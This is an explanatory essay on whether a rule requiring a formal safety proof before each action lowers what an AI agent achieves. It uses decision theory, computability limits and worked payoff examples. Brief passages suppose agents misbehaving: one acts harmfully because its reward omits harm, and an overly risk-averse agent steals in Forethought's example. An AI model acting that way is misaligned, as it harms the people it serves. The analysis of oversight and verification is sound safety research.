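# Does requiring proof before every action make an AI agent achieve less?

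## Expected utility under a proof requirement

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as booking travel or repairing software. Some of the actions open to it do damage. Its builders can try to prevent these by testing the agent on many cases, monitoring it with a second program, or having a person approve each step. A stricter method comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove by logic that a program or circuit meets a written requirement. Under the strict proof rule, an agent may take an action only if it has first found a proof that the action meets a stated safety condition.

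Requiring proof is attractive because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, not only the cases somebody has tested. But many harmless actions have no proof that a machine can find in the time it has, and searching for one takes computing time and money. An agent that has no proof takes its default action, which may be to wait, keep its present program, or ask a person. The rule therefore prevents some harm but also some useful work, and weighing the two is a problem for decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

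### Utilities, yardsticks and checkers

The central quantity is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Decision theory puts utilities in place of pounds, that is, numbers for how desirable each outcome is, and sums over the possible states of the world:

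EU(action) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

Orthodox theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes it, advises choosing the action with the highest total.

Whether a proof requirement makes an agent "achieve less" depends on which of three measures is used. The first is the expected utility the agent computes from its own probabilities and utility function. The second is how well it actually does at its goal, on average. The third is how much the outcomes benefit the people it serves. The first two agree if the agent's probabilities are correct, and all three agree if its utility function also includes everything people care about. Much of the dispute about proof requirements concerns cases where the measures disagree.

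A checker decides whether the agent may take an action. It is sound if it never passes an action that breaks the stated condition, and complete if it passes every action that meets the condition. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. But for many useful conditions, results in mathematical logic show that no checker can have both properties and always finish. Builders who insist on soundness therefore accept that the checker will reject some unproved safe actions, which are safe but for which it finds no proof in the time it has.

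Soundness also holds only relative to a specification and a world model. The specification formally defines what counts as safe, which may differ from what people meant. The world model is the set of assumptions about the environment from which a proof starts. If those assumptions are false, even a flawless proof can permit a harmful action, just as a faulty checker can.

The checker that rejects everything marks one end of the scale. Arbital's *Safe but useless*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, suggests a rock as an ideal mathematical model of a safe and useless agent. It compares over-strict safety measures to scissors with their blades wrapped in foam rubber, which can no longer cut paper. In its AI example, a very capable system sits in a box and may output only the fact that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory, after a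 separate program has verified the proof. People could very likely trust that output, but nobody knows how to do enough good with it.

### What the rule costs an agent with correct beliefs

The strict proof rule removes some of the agent's available actions, and the best remaining action cannot be better than the best action in the full set. If the agent's probabilities are correct and its utility function is complete, the rule therefore cannot raise its expected utility. An agent without the rule could always act as if it had one, and would do so whenever that was the best policy.

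D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes the same loss in an AI guided by moral rules. The AI can choose among actions A, B, C and D, but its rules let it evaluate only A, which it rates fairly good, and B, which it rates fairly bad. If it considers only these two, it picks A. That is a serious mistake if C or D is far better, as either may be.

The exact size of the loss comes from comparing two agents that run the same sound prover on the same action. Both act when the prover succeeds, provided the proved action beats the default. They part ways only when it fails. The strict agent then takes the default, worth d. The other agent treats the failure as evidence: it raises its estimate of the chance of harm, computes the expected utility of acting anyway, and takes whichever is higher. Hence

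loss = P(unproved) × max(0, EU(acting, given no proof) − d)

The second factor is the "positive part" of the difference, which is zero when an unproved action is worth less than the default. The other agent declines the action too in that case, so the rule doesn't lower expected utility. With several candidate actions, the difference is between the best unproved action and the best option the rule still allows. The formula leaves out the resources used for proving because both agents use them. Those resources have to be counted separately, and they matter when the alternative is to run no prover.

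Suppose a safe action yields +10, a harmful one yields −200, and the default yields 0. A sound prover proves 60% of safe actions, and each attempt reduces the agent's utility by 0.5. Let h be the share of proposed actions that are harmful. An agent that always acts, without attempting a proof, averages 10(1 − h) − 200h. An agent that follows the strict rule, and so acts only with a proof, averages 0.6 × 10(1 − h) − 0.5.

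| Harm rate | Always act, no prover | Strict proof rule | Same prover, failure treated as evidence | Chance of harm after a failed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.90 | 5.44 | 7.40 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 5.80 | 5.38 | 5.38 | 4.9% |
| 3% | 3.70 | 5.32 | 5.32 | 7.2% |

At the 1% harm rate, 990 of every 1,000 proposed actions are safe, and the prover clears 594 of them. Of the 406 left unproved, 10 are harmful, or about 2.5%. With these payoffs, acting is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 10/210, or about 4.8%, so an unproved action is still worth taking, with an average payoff of 4.83. The formula therefore gives a loss of 0.406 × 4.83 = 1.96 per proposed action, which is the gap between 7.40 and 5.44. The best policy at this harm rate is to act without running the prover, which saves another 0.5 per proposed action.

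At a harm rate of 2%, the unproved remainder holds 392 safe actions and 20 harmful ones. An unproved action then has a 4.9% chance of harm, and taking it loses slightly on average, so the rule no longer forbids anything worth doing. Always acting still has a higher expected utility than the strict rule, 5.80 against 5.38 per proposed action, because attempting a proof lowers utility by 0.5 and holding back the unproved actions raises it by only 0.08. The two policies break even at a harm rate of about 2.2%. At 3% the strict rule is well ahead, and an agent with correct beliefs would adopt it without being required to.

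More generally, for a gain G, a loss L, a proof rate r and a cost per attempt c, the strict rule beats always acting when

h × L > (1 − r)(1 − h) × G + c

The left side is the harm averted, and the right side is the safe actions forgone and the resources spent on proving. A better prover would help the rule considerably. One that cleared 95% of safe actions using the same resources would yield an expected utility of 8.9 at the 1% harm rate, compared with 7.9 from always acting. An unsound checker makes the rule less useful, but at a 3% harm rate the rule still does better than always acting until the checker lets through about 27% of the harmful actions. The same calculation applies when the checker is sound but the specification is wrong, because a harmful action that meets a badly written specification does the same damage.

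### Caps, risk aversion and absolute priority

Economists, engineers and philosophers have argued for decades over limits on risk-taking like the strict proof rule. Such limits are usually judged by the axioms of expected utility theory. Bales lists four axioms, and an agent whose preferences satisfy them behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third prospect. Continuity concerns a good outcome A, a middling outcome B and a terrible outcome C. The agent must prefer a gamble between A and C to the certainty of B if the chance of A is high enough, and prefer B if that chance is low enough.

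Engineers and investors often cap the probability of failure and optimise within that limit. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, point out that if one design satisfies every safety constraint with exactly the required probability, and another always satisfies them but costs a penny more, an optimiser that minimises cost under the cap rejects the perfectly safe design, possibly without the engineer ever seeing it. A proof rule has the opposite fault, because it rejects an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure no matter how much that option saves.

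Caps can also make information harmful. In an example from R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), restated in Charnes and Cooper's reply (1975), perfect information was worth less than a sample, and both had negative value. The prover in the worked example can have the same effect. If the harm rate is 1% and the chance of harm from any action is capped at 2%, an agent with no prover may always act, and earns 7.90 on average. With a free prover, the chance of harm is 2.5% whenever a proof attempt fails, so the cap forbids the action and average earnings drop to 5.94. An expected utility maximiser can never lose from free information, because it can ignore what it learns. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence leads to some situation in which the decision maker would rather not have information.

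Arzac (1974) shows in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* that a fixed cap on the probability of ruin violates the continuity and independence axioms, because it rules out even the smallest increase above the cap, however much expected wealth would be gained. He notes that the method's proponents partly concede this when they allow the choice of cap to depend on how much wealth it costs. To stay consistent with the axioms, he instead subtracts a fixed penalty from utility whenever ruin occurs. The case for caps is practical. Bordley and Pollock observe that product designers rarely have the training to write down a utility function but already work with safety probabilities. As a compromise, they treat the economic goal as another uncertain target and maximise the probability of meeting it together with all the constraints.

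Risk aversion gives up less than a strict proof requirement, because it sacrifices average money but is compatible with all four axioms. An agent is risk-averse in money if each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, a choice that costs $10 on average. The suggested utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets the degree of caution, with 0.01 as the running example. If the payoffs in the worked example were dollars, an agent with that function would accept a chance of harm of no more than about 1.5%, while a risk-neutral agent would accept up to 4.8%. At a 2% harm rate, the risk-averse agent would refuse unproved actions, as the strict rule does, but it would take them if the gain rose from $10 to $18.

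Forethought argues that cautious agents can still do good work, citing hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses push them to trade the fund's money almost risk-neutrally. The same essay concedes that caution can go too far. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing, an agent with α = 0.01 cooperates, while a more risk-averse agent with α = 0.1 steals. Caution about the agent's own resources also differs from caution about other people's safety, and only the second resembles a proof rule. Rival theories by John Quiggin and Lara Buchak build extra caution into the weighting of outcomes. To do so they relax independence, which makes them vulnerable to Wakker's argument about information.

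The third limit is absolute priority for safety. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) examines a version that the philosophers Paul Bartha, C. Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel defend. This version uses two utility functions. The first assigns −1 to a catastrophe and 0 to anything else, and the second measures ordinary gains and losses. The decision maker picks the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses the second function only to break ties. This rule satisfies every axiom except continuity.

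This model reproduces the strict proof rule if harm counts as catastrophe, the prover is perfectly sound and the default is riskless. The default and a proved action then both carry zero risk, so ordinary utility breaks the tie in favour of acting. But if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the prover has a bug, the default always wins and the agent does nothing. A working proof rule avoids this only because its designers decided to treat "proved" as "certain". Doing nothing can also carry risk. D'Alessandro doubts that a ban on causing any harm at all would leave an AI anything it may do, since every action influences countless later events, some of which will involve harm.

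Giving up continuity has a definite drawback. Bales shows that an agent that does so may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the worst outcome, the same amount to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. He also stresses that this isn't a sure loss. For each of the other three axioms, there is a series of trades that leaves an agent certainly worse off for violating it, but nobody has found one for continuity. People's ordinary conduct suggests they accept the axiom, at least for their own lives. *Continuity and catastrophic risk* (Stefánsson 2021) gives the example of someone who goes back across the road for a dropped £5 note, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Stefánsson acknowledges that conduct doesn't settle what is rational, but he also gives a stronger, formal argument. Suppose a person refuses ever to gamble with catastrophe for a slight improvement on an excellent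 outcome, but accepts trade-offs between neighbouring outcomes all the way down the scale. Those trade-offs combine into the gamble the person refused. To keep the refusal consistent, the person has to reject a trade-off somewhere, most naturally at the threshold where outcomes start to count as catastrophic.

Stefánsson aims his trilemma at the threshold. Suppose a government regards some number x of patients in intensive care as catastrophic. If all its advisers put the worst case at x − 1, some economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown. If even the least reliable adviser then suggests x, no economic gain can justify avoiding one. A sharp threshold therefore gives one extra patient unlimited importance. Blurring the threshold avoids this, but the rule then either allows choices to run in a circle or forbids every available option. An AI safety condition with a numerical limit, such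 as a maximum dose or a minimum distance, has the same structure.

Defenders of models that put catastrophe first say that, where probabilities are too vague to calculate with, such a model is a good enough approximation and likely to do better than one that requires precise numbers. Stefánsson allows that they may be right, and he grants for argument's sake that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, are all-or-nothing, so a threshold there isn't arbitrary. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) offers a different defence, arguing that absolute moral rules can deal with risk by drawing on orthodox expected utility theory. Others would rescue absolute rules by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies two problems with this approach. The agent's choices come to depend on how the possibilities are described, and below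 the cut-off the agent no longer distinguishes a small risk from a much smaller one.

Someone can impose a proof rule and still accept the continuity axiom. At a 3% harm rate, following the rule has higher expected utility than acting without proof. The dispute over axioms is about people who would keep the rule even if the harm rate were 1% or one in a million.

### Decision makers who count only what they can prove

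*Preference for Verifiability* (Rommeswinkel, 2026) is an axiomatic study of decision makers who care about being able to show afterwards that they achieved a good result. The strict proof rule requires proof before the act rather than after it, but treats unproved value similarly.

His example is a firm choosing how to cut carbon emissions. Planting trees avoids 70 megatons in states s and t and 10 in state u. Buying renewable energy certificates avoids 60 in s, 100 in t and 10 in u. Making production more efficient avoids 40 whatever happens. A certification-seeking firm values each option as follows. For every state, it takes the strongest proof it would then hold, finds the worst outcome consistent with that proof, and averages these worst outcomes by probability. In symbols, with V the set of events it can verify,

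U(a) = average over states s of: max over E in V containing s of (min over t in E of u(a(t)))

In this example, the probabilities of s, t and u are 5%, 90% and 5%, and utility equals megatons. Energy certificates have the highest expected utility, 93.5, against 67 for trees and 40 for efficiency. If the firm can prove that the world is in s or t but not which, certificates count as only 60 in both states. Their value falls to 57.5, so the firm plants trees. If it can prove nothing about the state, trees and certificates count as only 10 each, so the firm chooses efficiency. The proof requirement lowers the firm's actual expected utility by 26.5 megatons in the first case and 53.5 in the second.

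Rommeswinkel shows that preferences of this form follow from a weakened independence axiom plus conditions on how proofs combine. One condition is that a firm able to prove each of two events can also prove that both occurred. If every state is verifiable, the model reduces to expected utility. To an observer, the firm appears to dislike unknown odds, but it is actually concerned that it won't be able to prove the result.

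His most surprising finding is that partial progress in verification can make outcomes worse. In a version of the example without the efficiency option, energy certificates are slightly better than trees in state u, and t has probability 99%. A firm that can prove nothing chooses certificates, which is also the best choice. If the firm can prove state s when s occurs, it switches to trees, which do better in s, and the expected reduction falls by almost 30 megatons. Only full verifiability guarantees that the loss disappears. Requiring proof before action doesn't have this problem. If a sound checker can prove more without using more resources, the agent has more permitted actions to choose from, and an agent with correct beliefs cannot do worse in expectation as a result.

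### How a restriction can raise what an agent really achieves

The argument so far assumes that the agent has correct beliefs and a complete utility function. Real agents have neither, so choosing from a shorter list of actions can lead to better results.

An agent that picks the option that looks best will, on average, overestimate that option's value, because an option is more likely to look best when its value has been overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent gets 0.85 less than it estimated, on average. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler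 (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put it at 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart, where the original paper had 0.22.

Estimation errors can make a proof requirement look harmful when it helps. Suppose an agent has 30 unproved actions, each truly worth −0.5, and a default worth 0. With the same errors as before, the best-looking action appears to be worth about 1.5 on average, so the agent nearly always acts and loses 0.5 each time. Under the strict proof rule, it would take the default and lose nothing. The agent would estimate that the rule makes it worse off by 1.5 per decision, when the rule actually makes it better off by 0.5.

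The winner's curse still affects modern machine learning. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimisation can exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy has any true benefit, yet the fitted model predicts a definite gain for the policy it selected. Besides requiring proof, an agent can address the problem by shrinking its estimates towards what is typical for such options, or by evaluating its choice on fresh data. The 2025 paper's method trades a policy's expected value against the strength of the statistical evidence that it will beat current practice, so such evidence isn't an absolute requirement. A proof that an action is safe doesn't show how useful it is, so an agent choosing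 among many proved actions will still overrate the one it prefers.

A restriction can also make up for a utility function that omits a harm. In the worked example at a 3% harm rate, if the builders reward the agent for finishing tasks but forget the −200 for harm, the agent scores every action at +10 and always acts. It correctly estimates its success at its assigned goal as 10, but its value to the people it serves is 3.7. The strict proof rule lowers the agent's score to 5.32 and raises its value to people to the same figure. Someone who judged the rule only by the agent's score would conclude that it had cut achievement nearly in half.

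The improvement depends on the specification prohibiting the harm that the utility function leaves out. If the same people wrote both from the same misunderstanding, the prover will certify the harmful actions too. The specification may avoid the error, since it is often easier to write "never delete a file outside this folder" than to put a number on every way a deletion could hurt someone. But this may not hold for a given specification, so each one needs checking.

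Some losses end all later gains. If each action carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 actions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Suppose each action survived earns 1 point. An agent that accepts the risk every time can expect about 63 points from 100 opportunities. An agent that acts only on proof, takes 60% of the opportunities and runs no fatal risk gets 60, before subtracting anything for the effort of proving. The agent that requires proof moves ahead after about 110 opportunities, and after 200 it has 120 points, compared with an expected 86 for the other. The risk-taking agent's expected total can never pass 99, however long it runs.

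An agent that considered its whole future would already account for the risk of a fatal action, so the subset argument still holds. The proof requirement helps agents that look only one step ahead or underestimate dangers they have never met. If such an agent keeps trying everything in an unknown world, it will eventually try any action that is fatal there. Its gain from the requirement depends on having a default action that is safe to repeat. A robot that can stop where it stands has such a default, but an aircraft in flight does not.

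## A theorem prover that must act before its proof is finished

The worked example assumed that a prover clears 60% of safe actions. A prover can fail to clear a safe action because no proof exists, or because a proof exists but the search runs out of time. More computing power can help only in the second case, by finding a long proof sooner.

### Safe actions that have no proof

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs, the system cannot prove some true statements. Adding one of those statements as an axiom gives a larger system with the same limitation. Löb's theorem, a related result, limits what such a system can prove about its own proofs.

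Alan Turing's halting problem shows how these gaps affect programs. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that checks its own code with the predictor, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about this program either way.

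Some programs run forever without there being any proof that they do. If every such program had a proof, a machine could solve the halting problem by running a program while listing every possible proof, shortest first. Either the program would stop or the proof would turn up. But Turing showed that no method can solve the halting problem. The same holds for safety. Take programs that do nothing harmful while they run, and replace the final "stop" in each with a command that does damage. Each altered program is safe exactly when the original runs forever, so some safe programs have no proof of safety.

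Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. He showed that no checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A behavioural property concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks. "Never sends a password to a stranger" is one such property.

None of this rules out a proof for a given agent. Engineers can write a program with its proof in mind, and plenty of useful programs have short proofs. The theorems matter most when the checker has no control over the code it receives, because the agent writes its own code or an intruder can alter it.

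Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that this agent will commit a safety violation, even when it has learned each function with some error and plans imperfectly. He also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified arbitrarily will ever violate corrigibility, because such a method would also solve the halting problem.

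Nayebi then describes a "decidable island", where the question is only whether the agent stays safe for a fixed number of steps. An auditor can certify the answer in randomised polynomial time, which means that the algorithm makes random choices and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such algorithms usually have a small chance of error. An auditor can also verify the certificate without seeing the agent's private details.

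A fixed horizon makes safety decidable because, in the simplest case, the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it does damage. But an agent that first does damage at step 1,001 passes a 1,000-step check. The check may also be slow. If the environment can respond in two ways at each step, 50 steps give about 10^15 possible histories, too many to check one by one in a useful amount of time.

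Restricting the language is another way to make safety decidable. If every loop has a fixed limit and every variable a finite range, a program has finitely many possible runs, and a checker can in principle examine them all. But these restrictions limit what programs can do. "Retry until the server answers" has to become "retry at most 100 times", and the program fails if it needs another attempt. Propositional logic, which combines a fixed list of yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not", is also decidable, but it cannot express a rule about every file, including files that nobody has created yet.

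### What decidable proofs cost

A statement about k yes-or-no facts has 2^k possible combinations of those facts. For 300 facts that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the atoms in the observable universe. A prover usually looks for a counterexample, a combination in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Checking a single combination takes little time, but showing that no counterexample exists may take a very long argument.

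Deciding whether a propositional formula is provable is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method exists if and only if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Whether P equals NP is still unknown.

For decades, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, to estimate the computing time more precisely. It states that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding a true-or-false assignment that satisfies a list of clauses, each with at most three terms. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm found by an AI model. On their blog *Computational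 Complexity*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called OpenAI's announcement the week's big news. The refutations removed the support for hundreds of lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis.

Many of the old bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the new algorithms run in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows only a little more slowly than n. That running time is compatible with an older conjecture, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only exponents as small as n^0.99, or any other power of n below 1. Brunner and colleagues show how to convert many of the old bounds so that they rest on this conjecture, with an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi predicted that the research built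 around his hypothesis would not simply disappear.

The refutation hasn't made any prover faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. After several improvements of his own, the threshold is about 2^420 clauses in a favourable case with as many clauses as variables. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^8,600,000,000 variables. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can beat the earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however well it is tuned.

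These bounds describe the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. Solvers for propositional formulas already help to prove the safety of railway systems, according to Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann, whose work is described in Vice's *200 Terabyte Proof Demonstrates the Potential of Brute-Force Math*. The 200-terabyte proof shows that brute force can succeed but still leave an enormous file to check. An agent's proof rate depends on the problems it meets, so its designers have to measure it.

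### Cheaper proofs and unproved assumptions

AI agents have made formal proofs much faster to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, when people had expected the work to take years. They used Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each step of a proof. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. In a smaller test, agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the start-up's agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of checked code.

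This raises the proof rate r and lowers the resources each attempt takes, c, so the strict proof rule holds the agent back less. But these are proofs of known mathematics, most of which people had already written out in prose. A safety claim about a new action has no human proof to follow, and it may be false.

Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't test the world model. A robot's safety theorem might be that it stops before a line on the floor if its brakes deliver a certain force and the floor is dry. Lean can confirm that the stopping distance follows from those assumptions, but somebody has to look at the floor to find out whether it is dry. More proofs from the same world model would not help. They can even make a bad world model more dangerous, since an agent that needs a proof before each action acts more often when it proves more.

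The specification can also be wrong. Jason Rute gave an example on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users. Someone who wants to prove that a half is less than one might enter "1/2 < 1". Lean will accept a proof, but by default it treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the proof only shows that 0 is less than 1. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic guarded against such mistakes by comparing the statement with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, but a newly written safety condition usually has no trusted version to compare it with.

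*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the verification company Galois, lists five tasks: choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting large theorems into small ones, proving, and working out why Lean has rejected something. The AI models in that account mainly tried to help with proving. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 a fault in Lean's core briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

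### Belief before proof

Mathematicians rarely wait for a formal proof before they believe a theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote in a post quoted on Hacker News that he was already 99.9% sure the existing proof was right before Anthropic's agents checked it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that figure, because it gives every logical consequence of an agent's premises a probability of 1, as if the agent had already worked them all out. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* includes it among the problems that the difficulty of computation helps clarify.

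In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, a study that dates from 1995, Horvitz and Klein (2013) worked out how a prover can form such beliefs while still searching. They applied an idea from Protos, a system for urgent medical decisions that Horvitz had earlier helped to build. Protos narrowed its estimate of a critical probability until further computing was no longer worth the delay.

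They needed a prover whose progress they could measure. Many provers derive new statements from old ones until they reach a contradiction, and the number of statements derived so far doesn't show how close the proof is to finished. Progress is easier to measure with the matrix method, which adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and rewrites everything as a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives joined by "or". A path consists of one alternative from each clause. If a path contains both a statement and its negation, it is closed. Otherwise it is open, and describes a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If every path is closed, the conclusion follows from the premises.

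Suppose the premises are "if the valve is open, the pump runs" and "the valve is open", and the conclusion is "the pump runs". The clauses are "valve shut or pump runs", "valve open" and "pump does not run". One of the two paths contains "valve shut" and "valve open", and the other contains "pump runs" and "pump does not run". Both are closed, so the conclusion is proved.

With n clauses of m alternatives each, there are m^n paths. When the prover finds a clash partway down a path, it discards every path that begins the same way. With 20 clauses of three alternatives each, there are about 3.5 billion paths, and a clash at the fifth clause removes 14 million of them at once. At any point, the prover can add up the paths it has discarded to calculate what share of the search is complete.

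That share becomes evidence through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Let p be the prior, the probability before any search that the theorem is true. Let q be the probability that a search this long would have missed every counterexample if the theorem is false. If the theorem is true there is nothing to find, so an unfinished search comes up empty with certainty. Hence

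belief in the theorem = p / (p + q(1 − p))

As the search continues without finding anything, q falls and belief rises. When the search finishes, q is 0 and belief is 1, so a proof is the limiting case of the same calculation.

To estimate p and q, Horvitz and Klein ran the method on 750 random problems. Each had 20 clauses of three terms, drawn from an alphabet of four symbols, and a coin toss decided whether to negate each term. In 30% of the problems every path was closed, so the prior was 0.3. In one-fifth of the other problems, the search had covered 40% of the space without finding an open path. Finding no open path by that point therefore raises the belief that every path is closed from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68.

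They then sorted the terms within each clause before searching, so that open paths tended to appear earlier. After 40% of the search, the chance of having missed them all was now only 0.08, and finding none raised belief to 0.84. A better search order gives an agent more confidence for the same effort, even if it never completes the proof.

The experiment was small. Four symbols allow only 16 combinations of true and false, so a truth table would have settled any of the problems at once. Horvitz and Klein also computed beliefs from the data but did not test an agent that acted on those beliefs.

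### When to act and when to keep searching

An agent can use its payoffs to calculate how sure it must be before acting. With the payoffs of the earlier example (+10, −200, and 0 for the default), acting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 4.8%, so the agent's belief that the action is harmless must exceed 95.2%. From a prior of 50%, the formula gives a belief of 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that the search would have missed a counterexample if there were one. The agent therefore crosses the threshold once q falls below 5%.

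How soon this happens depends on how many counterexamples there are when the theorem is false. If the paths are roughly independent, as Horvitz and Klein assume in a simplified model, and N of them are open, the chance of missing them all after searching a share s is about (1 − s)^N. The agent then has to search the following share of the space before acting beats the default:

| Open paths if the theorem is false | Prior 30% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
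|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 95.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 31.9% | 25.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 3.0% | 0.8% |

A short search gives strong evidence when failures are common. But if the only failure is a rare combination of circumstances, the agent has to check nearly every case before it can act, and an unfinished proof is little better than no proof. Many safety problems are of this kind, because testing has usually removed the common failures already.

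Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that the agent should stop searching. At exactly 95.2%, acting is worth no more than the default, and the agent has spent its search effort for nothing. To decide whether to go on, Horvitz and Klein use the net expected value of computation, the gain in expected utility from computing further, after subtracting the cost of delay. For a search of x more paths it is

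P(counterexample turns up) × U(best action if the theorem is false) + P(none turns up) × U(best action at the new belief) − U(best action now)

Here U is expected utility, and the first two U terms include any utility lost to the delay by then. The agent keeps searching as long as the result is positive for some x.

Suppose the prior is 50%, a false theorem has ten open paths, and a complete search reduces utility by 4 units, at an even rate across the space. An agent under the strict proof rule searches until it finds a counterexample or completes the proof. If the action is safe, its utility is 10 − 4 = 6. If the action is harmful, it typically finds a counterexample after about an eleventh of the search and loses 0.36. Its expected utility is 2.82. An agent that stops halfway and acts if it has found no counterexample has an expected utility of 3.72. When it acts, it is 99.9% confident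 that the action is safe, and it does harm about once in 2,000 decisions. If it stopped after 26% of the search, just as its belief reached the threshold, its expected utility would be −0.69.

Under the strict rule, this agent loses 0.90 per decision, and it loses more when there is a deadline. If it has to choose halfway through the search, it can never complete a proof, so under the strict rule it might as well take the default immediately and earn 0. The agent that acts on belief still earns 3.72. The same loss formula applies here, with an unfinished proof in place of a failed one.

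If a false theorem has only one open path, the two agents do equally well. Searching half the space without finding an open path raises belief in the theorem only to 67%, and acting on that belief would lose 60 on average, so both agents take the default at the deadline. Without a deadline, both search to the end and have an expected utility of 2. When failure is rare and the potential loss is large, finishing the proof before acting is the best policy anyway, so requiring it doesn't make the agent achieve less.

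Horvitz and Klein warn that an agent can go wrong by looking only one step ahead. In the ten-path case, searching one more path at the start would barely change the agent's 50% belief, and it would still choose the default. An agent that evaluates one step at a time therefore never starts searching, because each first step takes effort and brings no benefit. It has to evaluate a long search as a whole to see that searching half the space is worth 3.72.

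### What the method needs to know

An agent that acts on an unfinished proof needs p and q, which the strict rule does not require. Errors in p and q can do far more harm than the strict rule does.

Suppose the agent assumes that half of all proposed actions are safe, when only a fifth are. If a deadline stops the search with q at 5%, the agent calculates that it has reached the threshold. The true chance that the action is safe is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or 83%, and acting loses 25 on average. A longer search makes this mistake less serious. Halfway through the ten-path search, q is 0.1%, so even with the lower prior the chance of safety is 99.6%, and acting is worthwhile.

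A long search gives no such protection against a wrong value of q. If the agent assumes ten open paths and there is only one, it acts halfway through the search, 99.9% confident when it should be 67% confident. It loses 60 on average each time it acts, while the agent that waits for a proof loses only the amount deducted for its search.

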